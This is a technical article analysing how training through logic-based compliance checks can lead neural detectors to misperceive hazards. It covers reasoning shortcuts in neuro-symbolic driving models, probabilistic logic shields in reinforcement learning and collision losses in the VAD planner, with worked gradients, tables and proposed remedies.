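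None of these remedies protects the detector directly, but the experiment offers an easy way to do so. Without the rule, Takemura and Inoue's network reported 67 per cent of the rotated sixes as nines. A designer could freeze a copy of that network and use it to supply the condition while a second network learns the upright digits. Each detected 9 would work as a label for a 6, and no gradient could remove that label. Neither Li and colleagues nor Takemura and Inoue try this. In the car example with the Reichenbach formula, a frozen detector would produce a push to stop in proportion to the reported probability of red, so a low-probability false detection at a green light would have little effect on the driving. There would still be no penalty for failing to stop at red lights that the frozen copy misses.

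## A driving rule learned with red lights and pedestrians confused

In the digit experiments, the rule was the only source of information about the sixes. A detector can also learn the wrong facts when the training data gives the correct decision for every image. Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and each training image is labeled "stop" or "go". A red light and a pedestrian both lead to "stop", so the label doesn't show which of them the car should have detected.

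*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in systems where a neural network maps an image to *concepts*, such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and a logic layer applies fixed rules to those concepts to derive a decision. The data usually has labels for the decisions but not for the concepts, so the network learns the concepts only from the gradient that comes back through the logic layer. It can learn to label every pedestrian as a red light, and the car will still stop every time it should.

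### An optimum with the wrong concepts

Let x be an image, y its correct decision and K the rules. The network gives each combination of concepts c a probability p_θ(c | x). For a rule like this one, the logic layer adds up the probabilities of all combinations that lead to y, and training maximises

L(θ) = average of log p_θ(y | x; K).

Marconato and colleagues define a *reasoning shortcut* as a concept distribution that meets two conditions:

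L(θ) = max L(θ′) over all θ′, and p_θ(C | X) ≠ p*(G | X).

G stands for the true concepts and p* for their true distribution. The first condition means that no other parameters predict the training decisions better. The second means that the reported concepts are still wrong. The definition therefore excludes ordinary errors, which better training would remove.

The truth table shows how a detector can meet both conditions:

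| Red light | Pedestrian | Correct decision | Confused detector reports | Resulting decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | go | neither | go |
| yes | no | stop | red light | stop |
| no | yes | stop | red light | stop |
| yes | yes | stop | red light | stop |

In each of the three stop rows, the decision is correct whether the detector reports a red light, a pedestrian or both. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every decision right, of which 26 are shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues derive a formula that gives the same count. If n combinations of concepts lead to a decision, that decision contributes a factor of nⁿ, here 1¹ for going and 3³ for stopping. The formula assumes that every combination occurs in training, that each image determines its concepts, and that the network can learn any mapping between true and reported concepts.

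### Why no gradient corrects the confusion

Let q be the reported probability of a red light, as before, and w the reported probability of a pedestrian. The logic layer computes

P(stop) = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − w).

When the label is "stop", training raises log P(stop). By the chain rule (the arithmetic here is the author's),

gradient on the red-light logit = kq,

gradient on the pedestrian logit = kw,

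where k = (1 − q)(1 − w)/P(stop). Both gradients are positive whichever object is in the image, and each is proportional to the report's present value. Take an image of a pedestrian with no red light, and suppose q is 0.9 and w is 0.1. The push on the red-light score is 0.089 and the push on the pedestrian score is 0.0099. The label strengthens the wrong report nine times as much as the right one.

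As q approaches 1, k approaches zero, and both pushes disappear while the detector still fails to report the pedestrian. Images labelled "go" don't help either, because they contain neither a red light nor a pedestrian and so only train the detector to keep both reports low on an empty road.

The confusion matters once a new rule treats red lights and pedestrians differently. Marconato and colleagues imagine an ambulance that reuses the car's detector. In an emergency, the ambulance may pass red lights but must still stop for pedestrians. The detector classifies a pedestrian as a red light, so the ambulance doesn't stop.

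Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) point out two further consequences in their introduction to the subject, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. An explanation of why the car stopped would cite a red light that isn't there. Formal verification, which proves properties of a system mathematically, also becomes unreliable when it depends on these concepts. A proof that the car stops whenever the detector reports a pedestrian doesn't guarantee that it stops for pedestrians the detector reports as something else.

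### Real driving scenes

The ambulance is hypothetical, but Marconato and colleagues also tested the problem on BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam frames. Each frame has labels for four actions (move forward, stop, turn left and turn right) and for 21 concepts that give the reasons for them. They used about 16,000 frames for training and 4,500 for testing. One rule is that a car cannot stop and move forward at once. Another is that the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle.

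The experiment used DeepProbLog because its logic layer gives zero probability to any action that conflicts with the predicted concepts. A pretrained image network converted each frame into 2,048 numbers, and a smaller network turned these numbers into concepts. The gradient from the action labels passed through the logic layer and trained only the smaller network. Most of the image processing was therefore fixed, but the trained part still learned poor concepts.

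Because the test frames have concept labels, the experiment measured misperception directly. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, on a scale from 0 to 100. The *entropy term* is an extra part of the objective that encourages the network to use all values of each concept about equally often across the data. The figures are averages over ten runs:

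| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Action and concept labels and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels, then frozen | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The two versions with the best action scores have the worst concept scores, so a team that chose a model by its driving decisions would pick one of the two worst at detecting concepts. When the network was trained on action labels alone, the standard deviation between runs was only 0.1 for the action score but 6.2 for the concept score, as expected if the training objective determines the actions but not the concepts. For some actions, the network reported the same combination of concepts whatever the true combination was.

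Frozen perception, in the last row, scored 21 points higher on concepts than end-to-end training on action labels, but 6.6 points lower on actions. Adding concept labels to end-to-end training gave equally good concepts and lost only about half as much on actions. Part of this loss may come from the labels themselves, since many frames lack the concept labels needed to justify a left turn. A comparison system without the logic layer scored 70.8 on actions and 62.1 on concepts. It also learned some unnamed concepts, which may have carried information that the 21 named ones could not. A system can therefore do well on both concepts and actions, at least if it doesn't have to guarantee that every action obeys the rules.

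An action score of 71 is also far from perfect, so some of the concept errors are probably ordinary mistakes rather than shortcuts in the strict sense. The stronger evidence for shortcuts is that a network of the same design reached a concept score of 60 when it had concept labels. The concept scores are averages over all 21 concepts, so they don't show whether the network confused red lights with pedestrians. That confusion would be easy to learn from this data, which has 5,381 labels for a red light and only 163 for a person.

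### Eight mappings and two pins

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) ask in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* whether a designer can detect the problem from the rules alone, before training. They treat the meaning of each network output as an unknown and search for every assignment of meanings that the rules allow.

Their small example has four outputs, n₀ to n₃, meant to stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each digit belongs to exactly one output, and there are two rules:

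n₀ + n₃ = 3 and n₁ + n₂ = 3.

Output n₀ can stand for any of the four digits, which settles n₃. The remaining two digits can go to n₁ and n₂ in either order, so there are eight admissible mappings:

0123, 0213, 1032, 1302, 2031, 2301, 3120, 3210.

Only the first is the intended one. A network that learned any of the other seven would satisfy both rules and misread digits.

To repair the rules, an algorithm finds an unintended mapping, picks an output whose meaning differs between that mapping and the intended one, and adds a constraint requiring the output to have its intended meaning. It repeats this until only the intended mapping remains. If it first finds 0213, it can require n₁ to be 1, which forces n₂ to be 2 and leaves 0123 and 3120. (The paper's introduction gives the number left as four, but its worked example and a direct count both give two.) Requiring n₀ to be 0 then removes 3120,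 the last unintended mapping.

Takemura and colleagues prove that a set of rules can determine which output stands for which concept only if swapping any two concepts breaks a rule. "Stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" fails this test because it means the same with the two swapped. A set of rules can pass the test and still allow several mappings. Suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the last, counting 0 as the successor of 2. Swapping any two digits breaks a rule, but 012, 120 and 201 all satisfy the rules. Fixing the digit that one output stands for leaves only one of these three.

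Takemura and colleagues applied the method to eight benchmark tasks. The four tasks involving digits needed one or two pins each. For BDD-OIA, the search stopped at its limit of 10,000 unintended mappings, and the repair took 21 pins for 21 outputs. The driving rules and the pins already in place were never enough to settle the meaning of all the remaining outputs. This may overstate the difficulty, because they described the task with eight hand-made examples instead of the real frames. On a second driving task, SDD-OIA, the repair failed within 100 steps. They attribute this to weak rules, but pinning all 21 outputs should leave a single mapping whatever the rules are, so the failure is hard to reconcile with the algorithm as they describe it.

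The method also assumes that each output stands for one concept, so in the car example it can find a detector that swaps red lights and pedestrians but not one whose red-light output responds to both. A pin only specifies what an output should mean, and someone still has to supply labelled images or further rules to make the output match that meaning.

### What each remedy needs

More data of the same kind does not remove the shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained networks to add two handwritten digits, using examples of all 100 pairs, and kept only those that predicted the sums almost perfectly. With DeepProbLog, 96.7 per cent of these networks had learned a shortcut. The share fell to zero when a single network processed each digit separately, so that its output for one image could not depend on the other. A camera frame is not divided this way, because lights and pedestrians appear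 in the same picture.

A *reconstruction loss* needs no labels. It trains a second network to rebuild the image from the reported concepts and some additional style variables. If the concepts have to carry the image's content, the detector must report different situations differently. In the truth table, this rules out reporting a red light in all three stop rows and leaves 6 of the 27 mappings, including one that consistently swaps red lights and pedestrians.

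*Multi-task learning* trains the same concepts on several decisions. Suppose each image also has a label for what an ambulance should do, and the ambulance stops only for pedestrians. Only 4 of the 27 mappings get both decisions right, and all 4 identify pedestrians correctly. They differ only in how they classify the light when a pedestrian is present, because neither decision then depends on the light.

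The next table compares the remedies. The author calculated the numbers of mappings for the driving rule, and the results are F1 scores for concepts with DeepProbLog unless the entry says otherwise:

| Remedy | What it needs | Mappings left, of 27 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | people to annotate images | 9 with labels for one stop row, 1 with all three | driving scenes: 39.4 to 60.5 |
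| Reconstruction loss | a second network | 6 | digit sums: 0.1 before and after |
| Several tasks | labels for decisions that separate the concepts | 4 | sums and products of digits: 99.8, against 0.0 for sums alone |
| Separate inputs | one part of the input per concept | 1 | digit sums: share of shortcuts from 96.7% to 0% |
| Added constraints | the intended meaning of each pinned output | not comparable | driving rules: 21 pins for 21 outputs, with no network trained |

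The digit sums in the reconstruction row come from a harder version of the task, in which training covered only 16 of the 100 pairs and the networks already read each digit separately. Marconato and colleagues also tried concept labels in this version, but only for the digits 4 and 9. By their calculation, those two labels leave only the intended mapping, yet the concept score stayed at 0.1. It reached 96.2 when they combined the labels with a reconstruction loss and the entropy term. A rule set that admits a single mapping therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find it, even if the rule set was successfully repaired by Takemura and colleagues' method.

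Li and colleagues' dual variables don't solve this problem either. Marconato and colleagues argue that the method spreads probability over every set of concepts that satisfies the rules, including the unintended ones. In a later introduction, they conclude that finding effective remedies that don't require heavy annotation remains an open problem.

### Indifference instead of pressure

The penalty in the first red-light example favoured wrong reports, but nothing favours them here because all 27 mappings have the same training loss. Which mapping a network learns depends on its starting point, its architecture and how often each object appears in the data.

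Concept labels have an easier task as a result, because they have no penalty to outweigh. Suppose an image of a pedestrian has labels for both concepts, each with weight μ. The gradients become kw + μ(1 − w) on the pedestrian logit and q(k − μ) on the red-light logit. The first is always positive, so w rises towards 1. That drives k towards zero, and q then falls. Any positive μ is enough in the end. (This is again the author's arithmetic, for a detector that can adjust its two reports freely. The networks in the driving experiment had less freedom, and there concept labels did reduce the action score.)

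Placing a stop-gradient between the logic layer and a detector without concept labels would not solve this problem, because it would remove the detector's only training signal.

If the system learns to drive from penalties instead of correct decisions, training can encourage the confusion rather than just leave it uncorrected. Suppose the compliance check gives a penalty of 10 for driving on when there is a pedestrian and 2 for running a red light. When the car drives towards a pedestrian, reporting a red light instead lowers the penalty from 10 to 2. If the two penalties were equal, the false report would not lower the penalty.

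### What a perfect compliance record can show

DeepProbLog's logic layer excludes any action that breaks the rules given the concepts the detector outputs, so the number of conflicts between a car's decisions and those concepts is always zero. It was zero in every driving run, including those with an average concept score of 39.4, and it would be zero for a network with random weights, so it gives no information about the detector.

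A comparison with correct decisions from an outside source is more informative. A detector could map the four rows of the truth table to the four possible reports in 4⁴ = 256 ways, and requiring every decision to be correct rules out 229 of them. This excludes vacuous satisfaction, because a detector that reported neither hazard at a red light would make the car go. It also excludes false alarms on an empty road. The remaining 27 mappings all distinguish "a red light or a pedestrian" from "neither", but they differ in which hazard they report.

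Perfect decisions are therefore evidence that the detector works for this rule on roads like those in the test, but not that it can recognise a pedestrian or be reused under another rule. Testing whether it recognises each concept requires concept labels, a separate score for each concept, and images that contain one hazard without the other. A small set of pictures of pedestrians at green lights would expose the confused detector, even if none of them had been available for training.

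## A logic shield whose hazard sensors are neural networks

A *shield* is a component that keeps a policy from taking actions that would break a safety rule. Most shields classify each action as safe or unsafe and reject the unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a logic program that takes the readings of neural hazard sensors and calculates the probability that an action is safe. The sensors are the detector here, and the program is the compliance check. Every step from the sensors to the final action probabilities is differentiable, so training can improve the policy with gradients that pass through the rule, and these gradients can also reach the sensors.

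### From hazard readings to a safer policy

Two networks receive the same image. The base policy π returns a probability for each action, and the sensor network returns a probability for each hazard, such as an obstacle ahead. The program, written in ProbLog, a language for rules that have probabilities, combines the two. It computes P(safe | a), the probability that action a is safe in the present situation. The safety of the base policy is the average

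P_π(safe) = Σ π(a) P(safe | a), summed over all actions,

and the shield uses it to compute a new policy:

π⁺(a) = π(a) P(safe | a) / P_π(safe).

Actions that are safer than average become more likely and the others less likely. The agent then samples its action from π⁺.

In the paper's example, a car faces a red light and has another vehicle on its right. The sensors report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, on the left with 0.2 and on the right with 0.5. The base policy accelerates with probability 0.5, turns right with 0.2, and gives 0.1 each to braking, turning left and doing nothing. AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), a summary by Yang, lists all three crash rules. Accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, and turning towards one causes a crash with probability 0.4. Therefore

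P(safe | accelerate) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28.

The base policy's safety is 0.592, and the shield cuts the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.24.

Now suppose the sensor reports the obstacle ahead with probability 0.1, although nothing on the road has changed. P(safe | accelerate) rises to 0.91, and the shield lets the car accelerate half the time, as it would have without a shield. The last column of the table assumes that 0.8 is the correct probability of an obstacle. (Except for the published figures at a reading of 0.8, the calculations from here to the experiments are the author's own.)

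| Obstacle reading | P(safe given accelerate) | Chance of accelerating | Policy safety, by the program | Policy safety, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.776 | 0.674 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.911 | 0.595 |

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is always at least as safe as the base policy. The proof is correct, but it concerns the safety that the program computes. If the obstacle reading falls to zero, the program computes a safety of 0.959 for the shielded policy, but the actual value is 0.581. This is slightly below the 0.592 of the unshielded car, because the shield now shifts probability from turning to accelerating.

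### The safety loss and its sign

The shield rarely reduces a dangerous action's probability to zero, so training can still encourage a risky action that pays well. Yang and colleagues therefore add a *safety loss*,

L = −log P_π⁺(safe), where P_π⁺(safe) = Σ π⁺(a) P(safe | a).

The loss is zero if the program computes that the shielded policy is completely safe, and it grows as the computed safety falls. A coefficient α sets the loss's weight relative to the return.

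The signs in the paper's formula for the combined gradient are inconsistent. The formula adds the direction that raises the return to the direction that raises the safety loss, so an optimiser that followed it uphill would earn more and become less safe. The published version makes the intention clear, since Yang and colleagues give their goal there as maximising a combination of safety and return. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, who extend the shield to groups of agents, put −α log P_π⁺(safe) into a loss that training minimises. Both agree with the convention used here, in which training maximises

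expected return − αL.

### Which way the reading moves

Yang and colleagues write that "the gradients can be seamlessly backpropagated to network parameters during learning", referring to both networks. If a designer let these gradients reach the sensors, both the safety loss and the return would change the sensors' parameters.

Let q be the obstacle reading, s the resulting safety of accelerating (1 − 0.9q), S the shielded policy's computed safety P_π⁺(safe), and z the base policy's raw score for accelerating. The slopes of the safety loss are

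∂L/∂z = π⁺(accelerate) (1 − s/S),

∂L/∂s = (S − 2s) π(accelerate) / Σ π(a) P(safe | a)².

The first is positive as long as accelerating is less safe than the shielded policy on average. Training then makes the base policy less likely to accelerate, as intended.

The second slope changes sign where s is half of S, which is at a reading of about 0.69 in the example. Training on the safety loss lowers readings below that point and raises readings above it. A higher reading increases the loss by making accelerating look more dangerous, but it also decreases the loss by making the shield remove more of the accelerating. At high readings, the shield's effect is larger.

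Cutting the reading from 0.8 to 0.1 reduces the safety loss from 0.270 to 0.093, so a team that compared finished sensors by their safety loss would prefer the reading of 0.1. But gradient descent from 0.8 would not reach it. With the base policy held fixed, small steps from 0.8 raise the reading towards 1, where the loss is 0.184, while small steps from 0.6 lower it towards zero, where the loss is 0.042. As with the red light, training weakens the less certain detection.

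This partial protection comes from the shield. If the same loss were applied to the base policy, as −log P_π(safe), it would lower the reading from every starting value. The protection weakens as the base policy becomes less safe. If the car's base policy accelerates 90 per cent of the time, with the other actions in the same proportions to each other, the turning point rises from 0.69 to 0.87. If it accelerates more than about 98 per cent of the time, the safety loss lowers every reading.

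The return also affects the sensors, because their readings are part of the policy π⁺. When accelerating earns more than expected, the policy gradient raises its probability. One way to do this is to lower the obstacle reading, so that the shield reduces that probability less. This pressure belongs to the action term of the gradient described in the first section, which now changes the detector directly.

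The next table compares these pushes on the networks' raw scores. It assumes that accelerating pays 1, that the other actions pay nothing, that crashes cost nothing and that α is 1. Positive numbers raise a score and negative numbers lower it:

| Obstacle reading | Safety loss, on the obstacle score | Return, on the obstacle score | Safety loss, on the score for accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.032 | −0.093 | −0.150 |
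| 0.5 | −0.065 | −0.096 | −0.110 |
| 0.1 | −0.045 | −0.022 | −0.001 |

At a reading of 0.8, the return pushes the reading down harder than the safety loss pushes it up, so the reading falls. Holding it steady would take an α of nearly 3. At a reading of 0.1, the safety loss barely discourages the car from accelerating. Below that, the program rates accelerating as safer than the average action, so the loss begins to encourage it.

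Real crashes can reverse the direction in which the return pushes the sensor's reading. If each crash carries a penalty of c and the obstacle is there with probability 0.8, the return pushes the reading up once c exceeds about 1.6. As with the car that brakes according to its own detector, the strength of this correction depends on the crashes that training includes.

### What the experiments trained

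None of this pressure reached the sensors in the experiments. According to the appendix, Yang and colleagues trained the sensor networks first and then froze them during reinforcement learning, so the gradient passed through the logic program only to the policy. The policy was a separate network, so updating it could not change the sensors through shared layers either.

The agents learned in three simulated environments. In *Stars*, the agent collects stars on a 15 by 15 grid without stepping into a fire. In *Pacman*, moving ghosts replace the fires. In *Car Racing*, a car must follow a track without driving onto the grass. Each environment had an easier and a harder version, and every agent trained for 600,000 steps with five random seeds.

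The sensors learned from 3,000 random images for each grid game and 2,000 for the racing game. Their accuracy exceeded 99 per cent on a validation set of only 100 examples. If one wrong reading makes the whole image count as an error, the sensors made no errors on those 100 images, which could plausibly happen with a true error rate of up to 3 per cent.

The comparison agents were PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm with no shield, and PPO with a rejection-based shield. A third version of the shield accepted any proposed action with a small probability, to make it less dependent on its sensors. The table gives violations with the neural sensors, accumulated over the whole of training and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The author calculated the averages from the published results:

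| Environment | No shield | Rejection | Rejection with random exceptions | Logic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stars, with random slips | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
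| Average violations | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Average return | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

On these averages, the logic shield led to 58 per cent fewer violations than using no shield and 41 per cent fewer than the rejection-based shield. The paper reports reductions of 51.3 and 24.5 per cent, but the 24.5 looks like an absolute difference on the 0-to-1 scale rather than a relative reduction. Most of the advantage over rejection comes from Car Racing and the slippery version of Stars. In Pacman, the logic shield does only slightly better than rejection with random exceptions.

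These are true violations, meaning ones that actually occurred in the environment. Yang and colleagues plotted the program's own safety estimate separately. For each environment, they also chose the α and the rate of random exceptions that gave the fewest true violations, which makes the tuned agents look somewhat better than they are.

With perfect readings in place of the neural sensors, the logic shield's average violations were 0.34 and its return was 0.64, about the same as before. Sensor errors made no visible difference at this accuracy, so the experiment can't show how the shield would perform with a poor detector or one that training has made worse.

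The racing results show a different gap between reported and true violations. On both tracks, agents with the rejection-based shield committed more violations than agents with no shield, even when the sensors were perfect. Yang and colleagues explain that the sensors detect nearby grass but not the car's speed or grip, so an action that looks safe can still carry the car off the track. Agents that were allowed to take some risks learned to deal with this.

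The racing rules as printed also have a gap that a trainable sensor could exploit. They count accelerating as unsafe if there is grass on exactly one side. If the left sensor reports 0.9 and the right 0.1, the program's probability of ending up on the grass is 0.82. Raising the right reading to 0.9 lowers that probability to 0.18. (This calculation is the author's.) A sensor usually satisfies a rule vacuously by failing to report a hazard, but here a false alarm would also work.

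### Removing one gradient at a time

Yang and colleagues also trained agents with only the gradient that passes the return through the shield and agents with only the gradient of the safety loss. Averaged over the six environments, the results were:

| Gradients used | Violations, neural sensors | Return, neural sensors | Violations, perfect sensors | Return, perfect sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
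| Safety loss only | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Return through the shield only | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.64 |

Using both gradients gave the fewest violations on average, but a somewhat lower return than using the shielded return alone. The benefit varied considerably. With neural sensors, adding the safety loss cut violations from 0.29 to 0.01 in the easier version of Stars but made no difference in Pacman. In Car Racing, the safety loss alone led to fewer violations than the shielded return alone (0.25 against 0.42 on the smoother track). Agents trained with only the safety loss still earned high returns in some cases, so they presumably kept an ordinary reward gradient and lost only the shield. In that version, the loss would lower a trainable sensor's reading from any starting value.

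Increasing the weight α on the safety loss helped only up to a point. With α at 5, the average return fell to 0.30 and average violations rose to 0.60, nearly twice their level at the chosen α values, which lay between 0.1 and 1. The sensors were fixed, so training could not have damaged their perception. The policy may instead have learned too little about its task to avoid violations. A future test of trainable sensors would need this frozen version as a control, because a rise in true violations is not enough to identify misperception.

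Yang and colleagues found evidence that a differentiable shield can train a safer policy when its sensors are accurate and stay fixed. They did not test sensors trained through the safety loss. The formulas imply that this loss would put pressure on such sensors, but no experiment in the paper measures whether that pressure would cause misperception.

### Why rejection leaves the sensors alone

A rejection-based shield needs a yes or no for each hazard, so it rounds the sensor readings. In one example from the paper, four sensors give the probability of fire in each direction as 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Rounding turns these into 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the shield forbids the first move and treats the last as perfectly safe, although it has a 40 per cent chance of ending in fire. The logic shield uses the unrounded 0.4 and makes that move less likely.

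The two kinds of shield also train the policy differently. With rejection, the agent samples actions from the base policy until the shield accepts one. The algorithm then updates the base policy as if it had chosen that action unaided. Because of this mismatch, the agent may settle on a poor policy even with perfect safety information. With the logic shield, the algorithm updates the shielded policy that actually chose the action. Yang and colleagues prove that this training converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect. The agent can also learn from the computed danger of actions it didn't take.

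In the rejection-based design, neither the return nor a safety penalty can change the sensors' readings through the update, because the update contains no derivative of the shield and the rounding step would block one anyway. This advantage seems unintended. The policy can still learn to exploit errors that the sensors already make.

A designer can keep both the logic shield's benefits and this protection. A stop-gradient on the sensor readings blocks the gradient that would change the sensors, but leaves intact the gradient that trains the policy, which passes through π. Freezing the sensors, as Yang and colleagues did, has the same effect on the policy.

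### Where later shields get their readings

Later versions of the logic shield mostly avoid learned perception. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Debot, Venturato and colleagues (2025) built one for MiniHack, a family of dungeon games, and always used perfect sensors because the game provides its state in symbolic form. In a two-player hunting game, Chatterji and Acar calculate each "sensor" value by comparing the agent's past actions with the game's equilibrium strategy. The agent's actions can change these values, but there is no sensor network for a gradient to alter.

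*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, the shield's short lookahead. The original shield can look several steps ahead, but the computation required grows very quickly. In Pacman, Yang and colleagues needed 4 sensors and a hundredth of a second per evaluation to look one step ahead, but 40 sensors and 27 seconds to look four steps ahead. Ascari and colleagues instead shield whole *options*, which are behaviours that last many steps, such as driving to the next junction. A learned *safety critic* estimates the probability that an option will finish without a violation.

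At each step, the critic's estimate moves towards the target

y = P(safe | a) [β + (1 − β) P̂],

where β is the probability that the option ends at the next state and P̂ is the critic's estimate of the option's safety from there. Training treats y as a constant, which amounts to a stop-gradient on the target. Like the reward predictor in DreamerV3, the critic learns to match its target, so it has no built-in preference for reporting safety.

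However, the critic can only be as accurate as P(safe | a), which here involves no learned perception. The agent receives its coordinates and a signal for whether it is school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route. Ascari and colleagues assume that the readings of the neighbouring cells are free of noise and that the rules are correct. They tested their shield in a small town where the agent sometimes involuntarily repeats its last move. It had 98 per cent fewer violations than the one-step version when they trained the critic beforehand, and 75 per cent fewer when the critic learned alongside the policy. With a faulty detector, errors would compound over the steps of an option. If each of ten steps is 90 per cent safe but a sensor makes it look 99 per cent safe, the critic would learn a safety of 0.90 for an option whose true safety is 0.35.

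Other recent shields use neural perception and try to account for its errors. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calibrates the perception network on observations paired with the actual state, so that the network returns a set of possible states that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) also argues that a meaningful guarantee requires an accurate model of perception uncertainty. The measured error rates would no longer apply if a safety loss changed the network after calibration.

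Gradients through safety rules can also train a detector well if the objective uses true labels for whether each rule was violated. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) trains a robot's hazard detectors with labels for whether each observation satisfies or violates each rule. When the label is "violated", the loss falls as the detector reports more danger. The safety loss of Yang and colleagues has the same form, but with every label set to "safe". That is reasonable for training a policy, which should act so that the label is true, but it gives a detector the wrong label in every dangerous scene. True labels remove this bias, although a detector can still confuse two hazards that break the same rule, as the driving network could confuse red lights and pedestrians.

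## Driving planners penalised for hitting objects that they themselves predict

Yang and colleagues froze their hazard sensors before the policy began to learn, but many planners for self-driving cars train perception and driving together. Some of these planners compute a collision penalty from the positions that the same network predicts for other vehicles. One example is *VAD* (Vectorized Autonomous Driving; Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which takes images from six cameras and plans the car's path for the next three seconds. It also predicts where other road users will go and where the edges of the road are, and its training loss penalises paths that come too close to either.

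VAD's policy plans the path, its detector predicts the vehicles and road lines, and its losses check compliance by comparing the path with those predictions. If the detector places a parked van four metres to the left of its real position, the losses miss the violation when the path goes straight through the real van.

### From camera images to a planned path

VAD first converts the camera images into a top-down grid of features. It then uses 300 *agent queries*, learned vectors that can each pick out one road user, to collect information from this grid. For each road user, the network decodes a position, a class and several possible future trajectories, with a confidence score for each trajectory. It similarly uses *map queries* to detect lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings, which it draws as chains of 20 points.

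One more vector, the *ego query*, stands for the car itself. It gathers information from the agent queries and then from the map queries. A small network takes the result and a command such as "turn left" and outputs a path.

Three planning losses compare this path with the decoded vehicles and lines. The *collision loss* penalises a path that comes within 1.5 metres of a predicted vehicle sideways or 3 metres lengthwise. The *boundary loss* penalises one that comes within 1 metre of a predicted road boundary. The *direction loss* grows with the angle between the car's movement and the nearest predicted lane divider, if that divider lies within 2 metres.

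All three losses apply only during training. When driving, VAD follows its planned path without a further check. None of the losses covers red lights, although the version of VAD for the CARLA driving simulator has an extra branch that classifies the light and passes its features to the planner.

### Ways to lower the collision loss

At each future time step t, the collision loss considers the predicted vehicle closest to the planned position. Let d_i(t) be the distance between them in direction i, either sideways or lengthwise, and δ_i the safety distance in that direction. Over T time steps, the loss is

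L_col = (1/T) Σ max(0, δ_i − d_i(t)), summed over both directions and all time steps.

This example uses only the sideways distance at one time step. The car's planned position is e and the vehicle's predicted position, one metre to the right, is a, so d = a − e = 1. The loss is (1.5 − 1)/T. Its slope is 1/T in e and −1/T in a, so a training step pushes the planned path to the left and the predicted vehicle to the right with equal strength. The slopes are always equal and opposite because the loss depends only on the gap between the two positions. The calculations in this part and the next two are the author's.

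The loss can also disappear without any movement. Jiang and colleagues leave out every vehicle whose confidence is below 0.5, so a vehicle's contribution falls to zero when its confidence drops from 0.51 to 0.49. On either side of the threshold, a small change in confidence doesn't affect the collision loss, so the loss has no gradient that pushes confidence down. It also has no gradient that changes which of a vehicle's possible futures is chosen, because it uses only the most confident one.

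| Change that lowers the loss | Gradient from the collision loss |
|---|---|
| The planned path moves away from the vehicle | Yes |
| The predicted vehicle moves away from the path | Yes, unless a stop-gradient blocks it |
| The vehicle's confidence falls below 0.5 | No |
| A different future becomes the most confident | No |

Training can still push a vehicle's confidence score below the threshold by accident, for example when another loss changes the shared features. Choosing checkpoints by their collision loss would then favour a network that no longer detects the vehicle. Counting collisions with annotated vehicles instead would avoid this.

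Changing the predicted map can also lower the boundary and direction losses. If the planned path drifts towards the kerb, either steering back or predicting a wider road lowers the boundary loss. If the path runs at an angle to its lane, turning the predicted lane divider to match lowers the direction loss. Both losses ignore map lines with a confidence below 0.5.

### An open question about the gradient

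Jiang and colleagues do not specify in the VAD paper whether the gradient from the collision loss passes into the predicted vehicles or a stop-gradient blocks it there. They call the system fully differentiable and train it end to end, but that description fits either version, since the planning losses would still train perception by another route if there were a stop-gradient. The overview they published with their code does not mention the matter either. The pressure on VAD's predicted vehicles follows from the mathematics only if there is no such stop-gradient.

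The other route runs from the loss to the planned path, then through the ego query to the agent and map queries, and from there to the image features. The planner also uses the predicted positions of other road users when it gathers information about them. A gradient along this route may make the predicted vehicles drift by changing the shared features, but it does not specifically reward moving them out of the way. Blocking this route too would require a stop-gradient at the planner's input, and training the planner could then no longer improve the features it uses.

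### What keeps the predicted vehicles in place

The full training objective is a weighted sum of six losses:

L = ω₁L_map + ω₂L_mot + ω₃L_col + ω₄L_bd + ω₅L_dir + ω₆L_imi.

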